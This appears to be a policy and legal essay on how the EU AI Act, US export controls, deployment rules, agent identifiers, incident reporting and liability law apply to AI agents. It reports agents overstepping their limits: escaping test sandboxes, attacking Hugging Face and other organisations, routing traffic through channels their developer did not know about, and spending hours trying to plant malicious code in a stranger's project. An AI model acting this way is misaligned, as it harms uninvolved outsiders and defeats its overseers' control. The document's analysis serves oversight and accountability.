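OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during security exercises. Two exemptions in the AI Act might apply to these cases. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service.

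The Commission has been moving slowly towards a formal case against OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies briefed it before they went public, and it sent them requests for information in October. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings as early as that month, though this could slip to January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies.

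The companies have a reasonable argument that the Act doesn't apply. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* advises that the Act generally doesn't cover models used only internally, as long as they aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect individuals' rights. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that an in-house model is out of scope. According to Pistillo, such a model could be covered because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU, so a developer that gives its staff there a new model may already have put it into service. But Pistillo concludes that testing before that point arguably remains exempt. On this reading, whether OpenAI's research model was covered depends on whether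 the company was already using it for its own work, and where.

Another argument starts from models that the Act clearly covers, whose developers must manage risks over the whole lifecycle, including before release. The Commission considers the lifecycle to begin with the main training run, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025). GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack and is a commercial product, so its tests are easier to bring under the Act than the research model's. If the two models came from the same training run, the Commission could try to treat them as one, but OpenAI hasn't published enough to show whether they did.

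A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* offered a third view. The Commission won't enforce the rules during testing, but the Act applies once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. This is appealing as policy but awkward as law, because a company can't breach a duty to assess the risk of escape unless that duty exists before the escape. The people who spoke to Bloomberg described the possible breach better, as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

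The wording of Article 2(8) doesn't support the official's view either. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing that a company arranges outside the laboratory to gather data. An agent that escapes from a sandbox reaches the real world without anyone having arranged it, so the escape doesn't fit that definition.

The Commission's case therefore looks strongest for models that the companies sold or were preparing to sell, and weakest for a pure research model. Applying the Act to every laboratory experiment would also hinder safety research, because developers learn most about dangerous capabilities by testing models with safeguards off. Requiring developers to contain such tests would burden them less than requiring them to make every experimental model safe. California avoided much of this argument because SB 53 explicitly requires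 large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

### Export controls on weights

The January 2025 export rule required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere in the world. It covered those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. No existing model was thought to qualify at the time.

The rule exempted published weights and any closed model that took less computing to train than the most powerful open one. This was a sensible application of marginal risk, since there is little point in withholding a model from people who can download a better one. But the computing used in training is an imperfect measure of capability, because it excludes the computing a model uses while working on a task, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a growing source of improvement, and it also excludes the harness.

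The rule never had much effect. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and stop enforcing it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in force. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a new regulation removed the control on weights on 19 November 2026. The new regulation focuses on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. This may slow the training of rival models, but an intruder needs far less computing power to run a few agents.

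Between those two dates, the government showed that it could restrict models without a published rule. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards for public use. It gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so that day it switched both models off for everyone, including defenders in Project Glasswing. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

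The legal basis for the letter is doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, points out that the department had long not treated remote use of software as an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may have lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The letter relied on powers other than the weights rule, so the rule's rescission in November doesn't obviously prevent another letter.

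Export controls address misuse by foreigners and little else. They don't prevent harm from an American thief, an accident or a hijacked agent, and in June they cut off honest users all over the world. Open weights make them almost completely ineffective. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that US government evaluators judged the open-weight GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. Controls on closed weights can therefore delay foreign access to similar capabilities by some months, much as limits on encryption exports delayed access to encryption, though for less time than officials hoped.

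### Rules for organisations that run agents

A hospital that runs an agent has to decide what the agent may access and who checks its work, whether the model comes from OpenAI or from a free download. Deployment rules cover those decisions, so they still apply when the model's weights are open.

Singapore published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to choose suitable tasks and limit an agent's tools and data before launch. It also advises them to name the people responsible for the agent, decide which actions need human approval, test the agent as a whole, monitor it once it is running, and explain to its users what it can do. Most of this resembles the advice that six national cyber agencies gave in May, though the agencies say more about accounts and access and less about who is responsible for what.

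Happe and colleagues want governments to require human oversight of agents in regulated sectors. They suggest using existing laws, such as the EU's rules on network security and on the digital resilience of banks. They acknowledge that this wouldn't stop criminals, but it would create a market for agents that are easy to supervise. The rule should cover only a short list of serious actions, so that overseers don't approve requests carelessly.

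Deployment rules are the best available response to accidents and hijacking, because permissions limit how far a mistake or a planted instruction can spread. They also help when an agent exceeds its task, though less reliably, since a capable agent may find a way round its limits. AISI's tests would have gone very differently if the agents had had no access to the open internet. The rules do not stop a determined thief, who can ignore them, and following them takes honest organisations staff time, which a small business may not have.

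### Agent identifiers and incident reports

An identifier shows a website or service that an AI agent is using it and who is responsible for that agent. According to Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*, British regulators asked this summer for evidence on how to verify that agents are authorized to act for their users. If identifiers become common and an agent crashes a company's server, the company could find the agent's owner in minutes.

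Agent identifiers are less useful when an agent leaves its permitted route. After Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI took four days to connect it to OpenAI's own tests. An identifier could have shortened that delay, but only if it had stayed attached to traffic that the agents sent through channels OpenAI didn't know about. A malicious user will leave the identifier off. Websites could refuse requests without one, but they would then have to tell agents from people, and they would shut out people who value their privacy.

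Incident reports help others avoid the same failure. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report of the Hugging Face attack but may not require reports of future incidents. One difficulty is that the Act counts an incident as serious only if it causes some actual harm, such as serious damage to health, property or critical infrastructure. California's law counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury, although it separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

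Under definitions like these, nobody would have to report a failed attack. Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a stranger's project and caused no known damage, yet the investigation that followed, which AISI published voluntarily, is among the best evidence on why agents overreach. Regulators would learn more if they also required reports of unauthorised action against outsiders, whether or not it succeeded. The extra work would fall on few organisations, and mostly on large ones.

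### What criminal law leaves out

Criminal law deals with misuse after it happens, whichever model the offender used. It places little burden on legitimate users if legislators define the offences carefully, which they haven't always done for software tools. The main difficulty is finding the offender. In the Thai case, the server was in Hong Kong and the victim in Bangkok, so an investigation would need the cooperation of at least two governments.

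The law can also punish an outsider who plants instructions in a web page. But when an agent attacks a stranger on its own, there is no obvious defendant. The user didn't know about the attack, so an offence that requires knowledge doesn't apply, and a court can't convict a program. The victim can only sue somebody for the damage.

### Who pays when a new model defeats the safeguards

The hardest version of that lawsuit would arise if, as Happe and colleagues imagine, the user or the provider changed a penetration-testing agent's model and the new model bypassed the maker's safeguards in a way nobody could have foreseen.

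Suppose a small testing company is using the agent on a client's network, and the agent breaks into the client's payroll supplier, which never agreed to any test, and does $1 million of damage. The supplier could seek compensation from the maker of the harness, the provider of the model or the testing company. Which of them is liable depends on the liability rule and on who changed the model.

| Rule | If the testing company changed the model | If the provider upgraded it without notice |
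| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault | The company pays if it should have retested the agent | The provider pays if it should have given warning; otherwise the supplier may bear the loss |
| Strict liability for the operator | The company pays | The company pays, and may try to recover the money from the provider |
| Shared responsibility | All three answer for the harm | All three answer for the harm |
| Responsibility follows control | The company pays | The provider pays |

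Under a fault rule, whoever failed to take reasonable care is liable. This spares the maker, which Happe and colleagues think is fair, though they accept that the maker helped to cause the harm and may have some continuing duties. But the supplier could end up paying for an attack it had no part in, and to prove carelessness it would have to investigate an agent that may act differently on every run.

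Strict liability makes the operator pay for damage whether or not it was careless. It also gives the operator a reason to take precautions that a court might never think of. Suppose an attack would do $1 million of damage, and retesting costs $2,000 and cuts the chance of the attack from 2% to 1%. Retesting then prevents $10,000 of expected damage, so a company that has to pay for the damage will retest. But a small firm may be unable to pay $1 million. Compulsory insurance would help, but it would make honest testing more expensive, and intruders would operate without it.

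The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whom Happe and colleagues discuss, proposes the most demanding form of shared responsibility. Many individually harmless actions can add up to a serious wrong, and Floridi would by default hold everyone who contributed fully responsible, whatever they intended, unless there is a reason to excuse them. This prevents contributors from simply blaming one another. There are good reasons to use this rule to decide who should help put things right, but using it to decide who pays compensation would direct claims at the richest contributor and could frighten volunteers away from publishing useful code.

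Assigning responsibility to whoever had control gives the most sensible result in both versions of the case, because whoever changed the model was best placed to test the new combination or warn about it. European law already takes a similar approach. Under the AI Act, someone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, makes anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control liable as its manufacturer.

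The directive also resembles the thought experiment in another way. It imposes strict liability for defective software, but exempts a manufacturer if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. It does not cover free software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so the payroll supplier, as a company, would have to rely on national law.

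A rule that assigns responsibility according to control should treat publishing a model's weights as an exercise of control, and judge that decision by what the developer knew about the model's capabilities at the time. Otherwise, the rule rewards developers for giving up control. A developer can't supervise anyone after publishing the weights, so it could claim to be responsible for nothing.

Happe and colleagues also compare the user to someone who acts through a legal agent and remains responsible for that agent's foreseeable actions. The comparison works well for accidents but less well for overreach, because employers usually don't have to pay for harm an employee causes while acting outside the job. An operator could argue that an AI agent that attacks a stranger is also acting outside its job. Courts should reject that argument, since an AI agent has no money to compensate anyone.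 After July 2026, it is also hard to call such behaviour unforeseeable, even when its exact form is a surprise.

A workable compromise would hold commercial operators strictly liable for harm to outsiders and let them recover their losses from a provider that changed the model without warning. Harness makers would be liable only for carelessness, such as relying on a prompt to enforce a target list when a firewall could have enforced it. These rules would give honest operators strong reasons to limit their agents, but they would do little about misuse, because courts can't collect damages from an intruder nobody can find.

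The ratings below are rough judgements of how much each option would help against each route to harm.

| Option | Misuse | Accident | Hijacking | Agent exceeds its task | Cost to legitimate users | Do open weights defeat it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing harnesses | Little | Little | Little | Little | High | Largely, as anyone can write a harness for them |
| Safe defaults in harnesses | None | Some | Some | Some | Low | No, but users can change the defaults |
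| Duties for model developers | Some | Little | Some | Some to strong | Moderate | Partly, once people download the model |
| Export control of weights | Some, abroad only | None | None | None | High | Almost completely |
| Deployment rules | Little | Strong | Strong | Some | Moderate | No |
| Agent identifiers | Little | Some | Little | Little | Low to moderate | Partly, as users can leave them off |
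| Incident reports | Little | Some | Some | Some | Low | Partly, as developers can't see private use |
| Criminal law | Some, after the event | Little | Some, against the outsider | Little | Low if narrowly drafted | No, but offenders are harder to trace |
| Strict liability for operators | Little | Strong | Some | Some to strong | Moderate | No, if the victim can find the operator |
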